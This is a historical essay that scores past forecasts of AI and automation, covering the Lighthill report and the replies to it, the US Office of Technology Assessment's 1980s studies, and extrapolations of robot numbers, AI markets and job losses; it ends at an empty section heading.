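The council printed four replies with the report, in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence* (1973). This partly made up for relying on one reviewer, since a council member who read the whole volume would have read most of the good objections.

Sutherland wrote the longest reply. He said that B should stand for basic research into what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful or resembled a brain. He thought robots mattered because they forced researchers to deal with shadows, clutter and other details that people unknowingly leave out when they describe a scene to a computer. He argued that the other two areas would run short of ideas and trained people without basic research.

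McCarthy made much the same complaint in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He argued that Lighthill's categories had no place for what he considered the main work of the field, the study of information and problem-solving independently of any application or animal. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

On this central question, later events favoured Sutherland and McCarthy. Closely related neural networks now handle speech, pictures and text, so general mechanisms did exist. McCarthy predicted that researchers would keep inventing general schemes of intelligence and that one would "most likely" prove adequate in the end. But he and Sutherland were mostly defending hand-written knowledge and rules, which is not what eventually worked. Sutherland thought progress on language and vision was speeding up, but a decade later factory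 vision systems still worked only in carefully arranged scenes.

McCarthy's predictions about chess were less accurate. He thought programs would probably not reach master level until they could recognise general patterns on the board, as people do. Belle reached that level mainly by searching more than 100,000 positions a second, which fits Lighthill's description of a fast machine with borrowed human judgement much better. McCarthy had also bet £250 on chess programs improving by 1978. He lost the bet to David Levy, an international master whom Lighthill had thanked in his report, when Levy beat the leading program that year.

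McCarthy was more convincing about aircraft. Lighthill's landing system worked because it had radio signals and a clear, straight runway. McCarthy pointed out that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI, and that driving a car in uncontrolled surroundings would be even harder. The driverless vehicles that crossed the desert in 2005 relied on machine perception and learning, as do the driverless taxis of 2026.

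Michie objected that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot experiments. In an analogy well suited to Lighthill, an expert in fluid flow, he compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which is equipment for testing a theory. The bridge between aircraft and birds, he argued, is aerodynamics, not wind tunnels.

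The complaint about consultation was fair, since all the correspondents Agar names from outside the council were working in Britain. But more American advice may not have improved the forecasts, given how optimistic many AI researchers were.

Michie soon had some better evidence from Edinburgh's robot, Freddy II. By 1973 it could assemble objects from a heap of parts. It found the pieces by sight and moved them around when they hid one another, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). Freddy II was remarkable for its time, but the objects were toy wooden models, so it did not disprove Lighthill's forecast about general-purpose robots.

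The other two replies were friendlier. Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and called AI a "rather pernicious label" that people should forget. But he warned that cutting off AI would be as disastrous as giving it privileged access to money. By October 1982 he had co-written a review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

Bushell puts Longuet-Higgins on Lighthill's side, which is mostly right. Longuet-Higgins thought AI was valuable chiefly for explaining the human mind, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for such work. But he also sympathised with Sutherland's version of category B, because the same general problems recurred in different sciences of the mind. He expected the most valuable work "for some time to come" to be programs expressing abstract theories of thought, rather than mathematical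 models of the brain. That was reasonable for about the next decade, but neural networks eventually overtook such programs. He played a part in that too, since his group had built an early neural network in 1969 and he supervised the doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading figure in the field.

The argument continued in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973. McCarthy recalled telling Lighthill that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Researchers kept studying turbulence, and by 1990 McCarthy could report considerable advances.

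In the same 1990 essay, McCarthy bet that the expert systems of 2010 would draw little on the applied projects of the 1980s and 1990s. He was largely right, since statistical methods had taken over much of that work by then. Lighthill's advice to stay close to particular applications was sound for the 25 years he considered but not for the period that followed.

### What happened to the money

Alan Bundy, who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, gives the usual account in his talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He blames the report for a drastic reduction in AI funding around the world, the so-called AI winter. Bushell makes the narrower claim that funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. Howe describes a massive, decade-long loss of confidence among British academics and, to a lesser extent, American ones.

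Neither Bushell nor Howe gives grant totals. The most concrete figure is that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979, but this is a poor measure of Lighthill's effect. The university reorganised the subject after its own inquiry in 1974 and moved Michie into a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins went to Sussex, and two more researchers moved to computer science in 1979, so some of those who had left the department were still working elsewhere in the university.

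Research at Edinburgh also continued. Williams and colleagues describe an influential version of the logic-programming language Prolog, a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English, and work on Freddy II up to 1976. Undergraduate teaching started in 1974–75, and academic staff rose from four to 15 after the Alvey programme began in 1983. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI work to flourish, with Michie sidelined. The quarrels he wanted to end were real, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the staff numbers.

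The claim that the report hurt AI outside Britain is much weaker. In his Communications of the ACM article, Haigh counted 1,241 members of the main American society for AI researchers and enthusiasts in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978, a time usually regarded as the depths of the AI winter. Membership measures interest, not grants, so a few leading laboratories could still have lost money while the field grew. But Haigh has another explanation for their losses. In 1973 the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. McCarthy, who ran one of those laboratories, also blamed Congress, and doubted that Lighthill had done much harm except to Britain's competitive position. The report probably hurt basic AI research in Britain, by an amount nobody has measured well, and had little effect elsewhere.

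### The tally

Of the 18 claims, seven were correct, six partly correct, three wrong and two unscoreable. That is a respectable record for 39 days' work, but five of the seven correct claims were predictions that machines would keep failing at something. The no-change rule would have produced those five predictions, as well as Lighthill's two mistakes about speech and handwriting. His best forecast, made about a decade before expert systems became big business, was that automation would advance through narrow problems and detailed knowledge. None of the 18 claims has a date error, because Lighthill never predicted when a machine would succeed at anything.

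## Expert synthesis: the US Office of Technology Assessment

Lighthill worked alone for 39 days. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) spent about two years on its study of factory automation and listed more than 70 outside advisers, workshop participants and reviewers. Its method was expert synthesis, in which a small staff gathers the views of many specialists and writes them up as one account. This removes the eccentricities of a single reviewer, but the result still depends on which specialists the staff invites.

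### How OTA made a report

The study grew out of a public workshop on robotics in 1981, where researchers, robot makers and robot users discussed four background papers. The Office of Technology Assessment published the results in February 1982 and took no position on them. The full study went to the congressional committees that had requested it, including the Joint Economic Committee and two Senate committees.

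The project had a staff of five, guided by a 24-member advisory panel. The panel was led by the president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, and included executives from robot companies, IBM and the tractor maker Deere, as well as union officials and academics. The staff ran three workshops, on technology, the automation industry and labour markets. They hired contractors, interviewed specialists and studied four workplaces and 14 training programmes. Early findings on jobs and training appeared in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation and the Workplace* (1983). Nearly thirty outsiders then reviewed or contributed to the work, including a CIA analyst and the head of the robot makers' trade association.

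None of these people had to sign the final text, which removed one reason for vague wording. The Office of Technology Assessment took full responsibility for it and noted that panel members might disagree.

OTA gave Congress policy options instead of recommendations, which suited an office whose governing board was split evenly between the parties. But the summary of the 1984 report comes close to a recommendation in calling it "essential" for government, industry and educators to start planning for automation's long-term effect on jobs.

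The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) used so many outside advisers that listing them took more than fifty pages of a mid-1980s annual report, but their number did not guarantee independent opinions. For its technical forecasts, OTA combined interviews with published projections, citing three sets as examples. David Grossman of IBM co-wrote one set and Richard Mueller of Control Data co-wrote another, and both also took part in OTA's technology workshop. Any agreement between the workshop and the published projections was therefore partly due to some of the same people contributing to both.

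OTA put much less work into its 1985 study of AI, one of four case studies in a review that Congress had also requested. The study runs to about twenty pages and relies heavily on the one-day workshop of October 1983 and on an article by David Waltz, an AI researcher who attended the workshop.

### Three dates for each problem

Five tables in *Programmable Automation Technologies* list 33 unsolved problems, from better drawing software to factories that run with only a few people. For each problem, OTA projected when a laboratory would solve it, when the first commercial users would apply the solution, and when the solution would be widely and easily available, meaning that a buyer would need very little custom engineering. The dates fall into five periods: 1984, 1985–86, 1987–90, 1991–2000, and 2001 and beyond.

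Many old forecasts are hard to grade because they don't say which stage of a technology they mean. Using a separate date for each of the three stages solves this problem, because the grader doesn't have to choose a stage after the fact. For example, a delivery robot that could find its own way through a cluttered building was working in hospital corridors by about 1990, and robots guided visitors through busy museums in 1997 and 1998. Carts that steer themselves around a crowded factory became a routine purchase only in the later 2010s. If someone in 1984 had simply predicted mobile robots "by 1995", the date error would be about −5 years for the hospital robot and more than +20 years for the routine purchase.

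The periods are less helpful, because a forecast for 1991–2000 is correct if the event happens at any time in those years, and a forecast for 2001 and beyond gives only an earliest date.

OTA called its projections "extremely tentative" and said the dates for commercial use and wide availability were even rougher, because they depended on markets and social conditions as well as engineering. Several of the specialists it interviewed thought some problems might never be solved. OTA also said a large increase in research funding could bring some solutions sooner. Because it gave no probabilities, members of Congress could tell which dates were least certain but not how likely any of them was to be wrong.

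OTA also noted that most of its forecasters placed the big advances in the 1990s, perhaps only because that decade seemed "far enough away to solve almost any technical problem". The point is a good one and applies to AI forecasts of any period. OTA still concluded that the 1990s would probably bring substantial gains.

### Robots in the 1990s

The 1984 chapter's overall forecast was that a number of major technical improvements would be available in the 1990s, particularly for robots and for flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of machine tools and conveyors controlled by one computer. OTA's ten key problems for robots provide a reasonable test of this forecast.

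| Problem on OTA's list | Position by 2000 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight arms and new drives | Some packing robots had carbon-fibre arms | In wide use |
| Force sensors | On sale for specialised jobs | In wide use |
| Versatile touch sensors | Laboratory | On sale, rare in factories |
| Several arms working together | On sale since the mid-1990s | In wide use |
| Flexible, versatile grippers | Laboratory | Handle many warehouse goods, with failures |
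| Planning and simulating movements from design data | Routine at large manufacturers | In wide use |
| 3-D vision in scenes arranged for the camera | On sale | In wide use |
| 3-D vision in unstructured scenes | Laboratory | In use, often with much custom engineering |
| Robust mobility in unstructured surroundings | First users, mainly hospitals | In wide use in warehouses and factories |
| Common robot languages | None | None across the main manufacturers |

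By 2000, six of the ten had reached at least their first commercial users, but only planning and simulation was close to being widely and easily available. The forecast was therefore partly correct, though a reader who did not know which stage it referred to could think it much more or less accurate than it was.

Three of the four failures, touch sensors, grippers and unstructured vision, involve dealing with objects that nobody has described to the machine in advance. OTA explained the link between touch and vision using an experimental sensor, a rubber pad containing carbon that conducted electricity differently when pressed. When attached to a gripper, the pad produced a kind of footprint of whatever the robot was holding, which a computer had to interpret almost exactly as it would a camera image. Even with a perfect pad, the robot would still have faced the unsolved problem of machine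 vision.

Shared robot languages failed for commercial reasons. Each manufacturer had its own language, and a shared one would have made it easier for customers to buy from a competitor. OTA's specialists had warned that the outcome depended as much on markets and politics as on engineering. OTA itself thought separate standards for applications such as welding and materials handling were more likely than one standard for all manufacturing. It was partly correct, since no universal language appeared, but robot makers did not agree on a language for each application either.

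OTA did better when it compared two solutions to the same problem. Robot arms of the time could return to a position they had already visited to within about 0.005 inch, but they were much worse at reaching a point specified only by its coordinates. One remedy was to measure an arm's errors and have the software compensate for them. Another was to watch the arm with a camera and correct it as it moved. OTA correctly expected the software to be available far sooner. Companies sold calibration software in the 1990s, when camera systems that corrected a moving arm were still mostly in laboratories.

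### Factories with hardly any people

OTA reported that many industrialists imagined factories where computers would coordinate design, machining and management with few workers or none. It judged both widespread use of such systems and virtually unmanned factories unlikely before 2000. In the report's summary, OTA called factories without production workers only a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years. These two statements should count as one forecast because they make the same prediction.

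Judging this forecast requires a resolution rule because some factories in 1984 already ran their machine tools at night with one person in a control room. A fair rule is that the forecast fails if factories making discrete products commonly ran day and night, staffed only by managers, designers and troubleshooters, before 2000. They did not, so the forecast is correct. Even in 2026, such "dark factories" are few, and most make a narrow range of products.

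The no-change rule gives the same answer, but many manufacturers in 1984 expected change. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and automation during the 1980s and had serious trouble with its robots. OTA's caution would have been valuable to a company planning on that scale.

OTA also had good reasons for its forecast. It argued that a factory that ran itself would need advances in AI that were "by no means assured", and that removing everyone might not be desirable, because people made a factory flexible and noticed faults. It expected the main near-term obstacles to automation to be cost, factory organisation, skills and social effects, since manufacturers had barely begun to use the tools already on sale. The California plant that General Motors reopened jointly with Toyota in 1984 also supported this view. It had much less automation than GM's newest factories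 but became more productive, largely through better organisation.

For automation in general, OTA forecast that basic tools would become widespread in the 1990s. This was partly correct. Computer-aided design and computer-controlled machine tools became ordinary equipment, but robots and flexible manufacturing systems remained in a minority of plants.

### What the AI specialists got right

OTA's account of expert systems was detailed and mostly sober. The 1984 chapter reproduces a rule from MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.7, that it is *Bacteroides*, a type of bacterium. A program with a few hundred such rules could match a specialist in a narrow area. Researchers had evaluated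 MYCIN in randomised trials, but it was not in routine use, so good advice was evidently not enough to make a successful product.

*Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* describes the weaknesses of these programs. Engineers often collected rules from several experts over a long period, and contradictions between the rules could be hard to find. The rules linked certain facts but left out the physiology or geology behind them, so the programs performed poorly when a crucial fact was missing, and specialists found their explanations unconvincing. General Electric's program for diagnosing locomotives needed major changes before it could handle a different make.

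OTA concluded from this that the next decade would bring incremental advances, and that only fundamental breakthroughs could make expert systems useful far beyond their current limits. This was correct. Companies adopted thousands of expert systems in that decade, but each one still worked only on its own subject. OTA had also been right in 1984 that expert systems would probably find uses in several areas of manufacturing but would not soon meet the hopes raised by their first successes.

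Researchers had tried to give machines common sense, or everyday knowledge, through scripts, which list what normally happens in a situation. A restaurant script includes ordering from a waiter, eating and paying. Scripts worked only if the programmer had defined the situation tightly beforehand. OTA gave the example of a robot tank, which would have to tell the trees it could run over from the ones it had to avoid. Nobody knew how to write down all the knowledge this takes. OTA judged that the concepts of the time were an inadequate foundation for anything near human intelligence.

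The Cyc project has since tested this view. Douglas Lenat and colleagues began it in 1984 to write down common sense by hand as logical statements. They and their successors entered millions of statements over the following decades, but Cyc never acquired a general understanding of everyday life. Language models, which learned from text, now answer most everyday questions that would have defeated Cyc. OTA's claim was correct, and it was more informative than the usual prediction that a hard problem will take a long time, because OTA identified the method as the problem.

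OTA was also right that vision outdoors and in the home would require much faster processors, better algorithms and basic advances in AI. The slow-moving Stanford cart used a computer that ran a million instructions a second. OTA cited an estimate that navigating at walking pace could take ten billion, or 10,000 times as many. The car that won the desert race in 2005 carried six ordinary processors with a combined speed of about ten billion cycles a second. The comparison is rough, since the car went much faster than a pedestrian and relied heavily on laser range-finders, but the estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

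OTA accurately described the state of continuous speech recognition and rough machine translation in the mid-1980s, but gave no date by which either would change. Its one forecast about speech, that advanced signal-processing chips should produce some progress over the next decade, was partly correct. Faster hardware did help, but much of the progress came from programs that, like Sphinx, learned from recordings.

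### The warning of a backlash

In April 1984, as investors and governments were rushing into AI, OTA wrote that if high expectations went unmet, "there could be a backlash and loss of interest in AI". It noted that the field had already been through two or more such cycles. OTA explained that it was easy to underestimate the work behind an expert system and to imagine uses too broad for the technology. In its 1985 study, OTA went further and asked whether expensive failures might cast doubt on the whole AI enterprise.

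Others had already raised this worry. OTA quoted a National Research Council committee that had warned the US Army about "unrealistic expectations" in 1983. In August 1984 two prominent AI researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, told the field's main American conference that an "AI winter" might be coming. A synthesis is a good way to collect such doubts, which specialists share with each other while companies advertise the opposite.

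The backlash began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Start-ups closed or changed their business, and many companies stopped describing their products as AI. Disappointed customers were one cause, and another was that cheaper general-purpose workstations had begun to run the same programs well. Large companies kept expanding their use of expert systems even as the field's reputation fell.

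The warning can't be scored under the rule applied to Lighthill's "may" statements, because its "could" would have been just as true if AI had gone from success to success. It was still useful advice. A legislator who took it seriously in 1984 would have funded basic research steadily and avoided staking much on one wave of products, which would have been good policy whether or not the backlash came.

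### What the specialists left out

OTA's most serious mistake concerned hardware. In 1984 it thought future AI would probably need "high-speed number crunchers" less than machines designed to process symbols and logic. In 1985 it added that custom chips for symbolic computation should greatly affect which problems knowledge-based programs could handle. Both forecasts were wrong. The market for symbol-processing computers collapsed, and modern AI runs on chips that do enormous quantities of arithmetic.

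This error followed from a larger omission. The AI case study has one short paragraph on machine learning, about programs that might devise their own rules of thumb, and does not discuss neural networks. Its paragraph on speech does not mention statistical training, which IBM researchers had been working on since the 1970s. The research on neural networks was not hard to find. Geoffrey Hinton was already working on learning in neural networks at Carnegie Mellon University, which OTA named as one of the three leading American centres for AI. By the early 1990s another Carnegie Mellon network could steer a van along a motorway at normal speed, using modest onboard computers. It only followed roads, but it had learned to do so from examples of a person driving, whereas OTA's specialists had thought of vision as finding edges and comparing shapes with stored descriptions.

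OTA described AI as a "very tightly knit community" concentrated in a few universities, with about 60 faculty members at the top schools in the three subfields closest to the market. The leading members it invited to a workshop described the obstacles to their own approach very well. They had less reason to bring up an approach most of them had rejected or ignored, and OTA had no procedure for seeking out dissenters. It had deliberately put unions and employers on the same panel to discuss employment, but it did nothing comparable for rival schools of AI.

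The specialists also overlooked menus, icons and the mouse, a simpler way to make computers easy to use. OTA reported hopes that people would type or speak to machines in everyday English, and it saw significant potential for this in manufacturing during the 1980s. Some factories used voice entry, and some managers queried databases in English, but most people learned to use computers through graphical interfaces. Apple had launched the Macintosh, which had one, three months before OTA's report appeared.

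The two reports sometimes disagreed. In 1984 OTA wrote that there was no active work on factory vision systems that processed colour, but in 1985 it wrote that such systems would soon be available. The later statement was right. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that different specialists supplied the two passages.

### The tally

The table grades the forecasts about technology that OTA made in the prose of the two reports.

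| Report | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Nearly unmanned factories are unlikely before 2000 | Still rare in 2026 | Correct |
| 1984 | Fully linking design and manufacturing is at least a decade off | Links were still partial in 1994 | Correct |
| 1984 | Factory vision will not be general in the 1980s | Engineers still arranged scenes for the camera | Correct |
| 1984 | Versatile vision in unstructured scenes is a long-term problem | Large advances came in the 2010s | Correct |
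| 1984 | A five-year-old's grasp of language is probably at least two decades off | No machine had it by 2004 | Correct |
| 1984 | Expert systems will probably be used in several areas of manufacturing | Used for diagnosis, scheduling and configuration | Correct |
| 1984 | Expert systems will not soon meet expectations | They stayed narrow and costly to build | Correct |
| 1984 | The main near-term obstacles are cost, organisation, skills and social effects | Better-organised plants beat more automated ones | Correct |
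| 1984 | Software calibration of robot arms will come well before camera correction | It did | Correct |
| 1984 | Basic automation tools will be widespread in the 1990s | True of design software and machine tools, not robots | Partly correct |
| 1984 | The 1990s will bring major improvements, particularly in robots | Six of ten key problems reached commercial use | Partly correct |
| 1984 | Language programs have significant potential in 1980s manufacturing | Limited use; menus did most of the job | Partly correct |
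| 1984 | A standard language for each application is likelier than one for all | No universal language, but robot makers kept their own | Partly correct |
| 1984 | AI will probably need symbol-processing machines more than number crunchers | The reverse | Wrong |
| 1984 | Advances in speech "may" widen its use in a few years | "May" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
| 1984 | Further gains in AI tools "may" be small beside the first ones | "May" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
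| 1984 | Unmet expectations "could" cause a backlash | It came, but "could" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
| 1985 | Expert systems will advance only incrementally without breakthroughs | They spread but stayed narrow | Correct |
| 1985 | Existing concepts are inadequate for near-human intelligence | Success came from other methods | Correct |
| 1985 | Vision outdoors and at home needs far faster processors and better algorithms | It did | Correct |
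| 1985 | Colour vision systems will soon be available | On sale within a few years | Correct |
| 1985 | Signal-processing chips should bring some progress in speech | Statistical training mattered at least as much | Partly correct |
| 1985 | Symbol-processing chips should have a great impact | Ordinary computers displaced them | Wrong |
| 1985 | Model systems will "soon" show that English can control power stations and weapons | No clear date or standard | Unscoreable |

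Of the 24 forecasts, 13 were correct, five partly correct, two wrong and four unscoreable. Nine of the 13 correct forecasts were that something would not happen soon, or not with the methods of the day, and the no-change rule would have got most of those right too. In the other four, OTA made more specific predictions about where expert systems would be used, what would hold automation back, which fix for inaccurate robot arms would come first, and whether colour vision would arrive soon. In each case the technology already existed at least as a prototype, and OTA's specialists had worked with it or something very similar.

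## Trend extrapolation: robots, AI markets and jobs

OTA's specialists could estimate when a laboratory would solve a technical problem, but Congress also wanted to know how many robots American factories would install, how large the AI market would become and how many people would lose their jobs. Technical specialists had no particular expertise in these questions, so OTA extrapolated trends, most of which came from market-research firms, investment analysts and economists outside the office.

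The method is simple. A forecaster takes a small current figure, such as the number of robots at work today, and applies an annual growth rate up to the target year. If the question is about employment, the forecaster then multiplies the number of machines by the jobs each one replaces:

jobs displaced = N × (1 + g)ⁿ × d

Here N is the current number of machines, g is the annual growth rate, n is the number of years and d is the number of jobs per machine.

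If N is 10 per cent too high, the answer will also be 10 per cent too high, but an error in g compounds each year. Hunt and Hunt, two economists at a non-profit employment research institute in Michigan, illustrated this in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), a study that began as a request from a state planning committee. If the United States had 6,800 robots at the end of 1982, it would have 55,470 by the end of 1990 at 30 per cent annual growth and 100,354 at 40 per cent.

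Past growth offered little basis for choosing between those rates. According to *Programmable Automation Industries*, a chapter of OTA's 1984 report on factory automation, American producers' domestic shipments grew by 87 per cent in 1981 and 40 per cent in 1982, and were projected to grow by 27 per cent in 1983.

A forecast range counts as correct if it contains the actual figure, and a single number counts as correct if it is within 20 per cent of it. Other forecasts are partly correct if the number, or the nearest end of the range, is within a factor of 1.5 of the actual figure, and wrong otherwise.

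### The AI market

*Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* reported forecasts from two market-research firms, International Resource Development and DM Data. AI products had brought in $66 million to $75 million in 1983, and the firms expected $2.5 billion to $8.5 billion by the early 1990s. OTA also reprinted a chart from International Resource Development showing a total of $8,536 million for 1993.

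*Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put the 1993 world market at about $900 million, so forecasts for that year can be checked. The table assumes that the lower forecast was also for 1993. If it was for 1990, the firm expected even faster growth, about 65 per cent a year.

| | Sales in 1993 | Ratio error | Annual growth from 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast | $8.5 billion | 9.5 | 61–63% |
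| Lower forecast | $2.5 billion | 2.8 | 42–44% |
| Commerce Department estimate | $0.9 billion | – | 28–30% |
| Vendors' share of that estimate | About $0.3 billion | – | 15–16% |

The market grew by nearly 30 per cent a year for ten years, which is strong growth by most standards, but it ended up at about a tenth of the higher forecast.

The comparison is rough because the forecasters and the Commerce Department probably counted different things. About two-thirds of the department's $900 million was the value of systems that companies and government agencies built for their own use. If the forecasters meant only products that were sold, the comparable figure is about $300 million, and the ratio errors rise to roughly 8 and 28.

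Other differences favour the forecasters. The department's breakdown of the North American market consists almost entirely of expert systems, neural networks, fuzzy logic (a method of control that works with degrees of truth) and language programs, so it can have included very little machine vision, which OTA had expected to be one of the fastest-growing products. Software companies were also building AI into ordinary packages, where nobody counted it separately. But the department would have had to miss $1.6 billion of sales for the lower forecast to be right, which is unlikely, and $7.6 billion for the higher one, which is not believable.

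OTA should have been more skeptical of these numbers. It expected expert systems to advance only in small steps, but did not explain how their sales would grow more than a hundredfold.

Its forecast for machine vision was pure trend extrapolation. Sales were about $35 million a year, and analysts expected them to double every year for five years. That gives $1.12 billion, which OTA rounded to "about $1 billion by the end of the decade". No sales figure for 1990 uses a clearly comparable definition, so this forecast cannot be scored.

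The definition matters even more for factory automation as a whole. In *Programmable Automation Industries* (1984), OTA reported that the market might grow from under $5 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990. According to a footnote, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, apparently using much broader categories, had put the 1982 market at over $24 billion, which was already within the range forecast for 1990.

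Market forecasts were sometimes too low. The same chapter cites a prediction that scientists and engineers would have more than 275,000 small computers and workstations within ten years, up from under 9,000 in 1983. By the early 1990s, manufacturers were selling more workstations than that every year. Workstation buyers wanted a general-purpose machine that already worked, and its price kept falling.

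### Counting the robots

American factories had around 40,000 robots at the end of 1990 and about 47,000 two years later, according to trade estimates. They were buying roughly 5,000 a year. These counts are imprecise, but an error of two or three thousand would not change the grades.

Hunt and Hunt collected the leading forecasts for 1990 before making their own. These included forecasts by Joseph Engelberger, who ran the largest robot maker, Unimation; the industry's trade association, the Robot Institute of America; and two financial analysts, Laura Conigliaro and Paul Aron. They also included a University of Michigan Delphi survey, most of whose respondents worked for companies that used robots. OTA used a projection by the consultancy Tech Tran, which it printed in *Programmable Automation Technologies*.

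| Forecaster | Robots in the US in 1990 | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 3.8 |
| University of Michigan survey | 150,000 | 3.8 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.1 |
| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 2.4 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 1.9–2.5 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Tech Tran | 69,200 | 1.7 |

All seven forecasts were too high. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because the forecasters worked from the same few years of sales and read one another's numbers. The five outside forecasts that Hunt and Hunt collected imply growth of 35 to 45 per cent a year from 1980. The actual rate from the end of 1982 to the end of 1990 was about 25 per cent.

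The Tech Tran projection looks like the most accurate single number only because of the year chosen. In it, annual sales grow by 40 per cent a year from 1988 to 1992, and the stock is the sum of all past sales, with no allowance for robots wearing out. Its 1992 figure for robots bought by American factories that year, 37,700, is more than seven times the actual number, and its figure for robots they owned, 133,800, is nearly three times the actual number.

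Before that, the projection was too low. It gave 14,400 robots for 1985, when the trade estimate was about 20,000. General Motors and other carmakers were buying heavily at the time, but they cut their orders over the next two years, and sales fell while the projection kept rising.

OTA warned readers that the figures were "highly speculative". It quoted an investment analyst who thought they might be 30 to 50 per cent too high and the trade association, which thought they might be too low, but did not choose between them. The analyst was right that the figures were too high, but by 1992 even a 50 per cent correction would have been far too small.

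Elsewhere in the 1984 report, OTA gave ranges for 1990 of 50,000 to 150,000 robots and $1 billion to $2 billion in sales. The actual number of robots fell outside the range, even though the top was three times the bottom. Sales were roughly half a billion dollars in 1990 and did not pass $1 billion until the second half of the 1990s.

### Why the cautious forecast was still too high

Hunt and Hunt believed that new manufacturing methods spread gradually, because managers have to find the money, train the staff and rearrange the factory, and most want to see a method work in one plant before trying it in another. They criticised press reports of a robot "revolution", and called their figure of 100,000 robots an upper limit, while others treated a similar figure as the most likely outcome.

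This assumption helped make their lowest figure the most accurate in the table, and they gave good reasons for slow growth. A government-commissioned study of the car industry had priced a single machine-loading robot at $125,000 installed, including $55,000 for the robot itself. Small workshops could rarely afford that, and companies typically expected to recover the money in two or three years.

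But Hunt and Hunt did not follow their own argument far enough. To judge how fast robots would spread, they had looked at two earlier technologies. One had grown at about 25 per cent a year. The other was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal according to coded instructions. Experts had expected it to transform metalworking, but its numbers grew by about 15 per cent a year from 1965 to 1981, and after a quarter of a century it made up only 3 or 4 per cent of America's metal-cutting machines.

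Applying the 25 per cent growth rate to Hunt and Hunt's 6,800 robots would have given a forecast of about 40,500 for 1990, almost exactly the actual number. Their forecast range instead implied growth of 30 to 40 per cent a year. They said the range did not depend on any growth rate, and built it up from separate estimates for each industry and type of work. However, those estimates drew on carmakers' announced plans and on the industry forecasts that they considered too optimistic.

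The forecast of 15,000 to 25,000 robots in the car industry by 1990 was probably accurate, since the industry seems to have had roughly half the national total, or about 20,000. The forecast for all other manufacturing was 35,000 to 75,000, but the actual figure was nearer 20,000. Robots spread from carmakers to other manufacturers much more slowly than predicted.

Part of the error came from overestimating what robots would be able to do. Hunt and Hunt expected between 9,200 and 23,800 robots to be assembling products by 1990, although they knew that most assembly was too complicated for the robots of 1983. General Motors planned to have 5,000 assembly robots by 1990, three-quarters of them installed after 1985, so its plan depended on machines that nobody had yet made reliable. The problems with sight, touch and grip that OTA's technical specialists described still limited assembly robots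 in the 1990s.

Slow adoption was probably the larger problem. Robots that could weld, paint and load machines were already on sale, but thousands of factories that might have used them did not buy any. A forecaster who took OTA's point about unused tools seriously would have seen that better robots alone would not produce 40 per cent growth.

### From robots to jobs

Hunt and Hunt estimated that robots would eliminate between 100,000 and 200,000 jobs by 1990. That is two jobs per robot, which would fit a robot replacing one worker on each of two shifts. By "eliminate" they meant the work would disappear, and they expected normal staff turnover to prevent most layoffs.

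Other forecasts were much higher. Pat Choate, in a study quoted by Hunt and Hunt, expected 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers to lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid to late 1980s. Two other writers predicted 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected only 150,000 robots, so each robot would have needed ten technicians for the prediction to come true. Editors and officials could have done the same quick check.

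US Secretary of Labor Raymond Donovan said in a speech that there would be a major shift from production-line workers to people who could program and repair robots. He added that by 1990 half the workers in any factory "may well be" engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists. Although he hedged the figure, he predicted the shift itself without qualification, and it did not happen. Production workers still made up about two-thirds of manufacturing employees in 1990, much as they had in 1983.

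The most influential large estimate came from Carnegie Mellon University, in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981). It was based on a survey of companies rather than on extrapolating a trend. Ayres and Miller asked what share of the work in each occupation existing robots could do, and what share future robots with simple sight or touch could do. Only 16 companies answered, and they disagreed widely. For operators of numerically controlled machines, estimates of the share existing robots could do ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

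Ayres and Miller averaged the answers and scaled them up. They estimated that existing robots could eventually replace about one million of the eight million semi-skilled operators in American manufacturing, and that the improved ones could replace three million. They thought this would take at least twenty years. They wrote that robots could conceivably replace almost all of these operators by 2025.

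This was an estimate of what robots could do, and it did not consider who would buy them. When OTA and Hunt and Hunt repeated it, both gave the upper figure as four million, apparently by adding the one million to the three million. But Ayres and Miller's figures for metalworking show that the three million already included the one million.

The forecast that the change would take at least twenty years was correct. The United States had only about 100,000 robots in 2001. By the mid-2020s it had nearly 400,000, which would account for nearly 800,000 jobs at two jobs per robot. Ayres and Miller also advised young people to learn something other than welding or machining. In the mid-2020s, more than 400,000 Americans across the whole economy still worked as welders, about the same as the number of welders and flame-cutters in manufacturing alone in 1980.

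### OTA's view of employment

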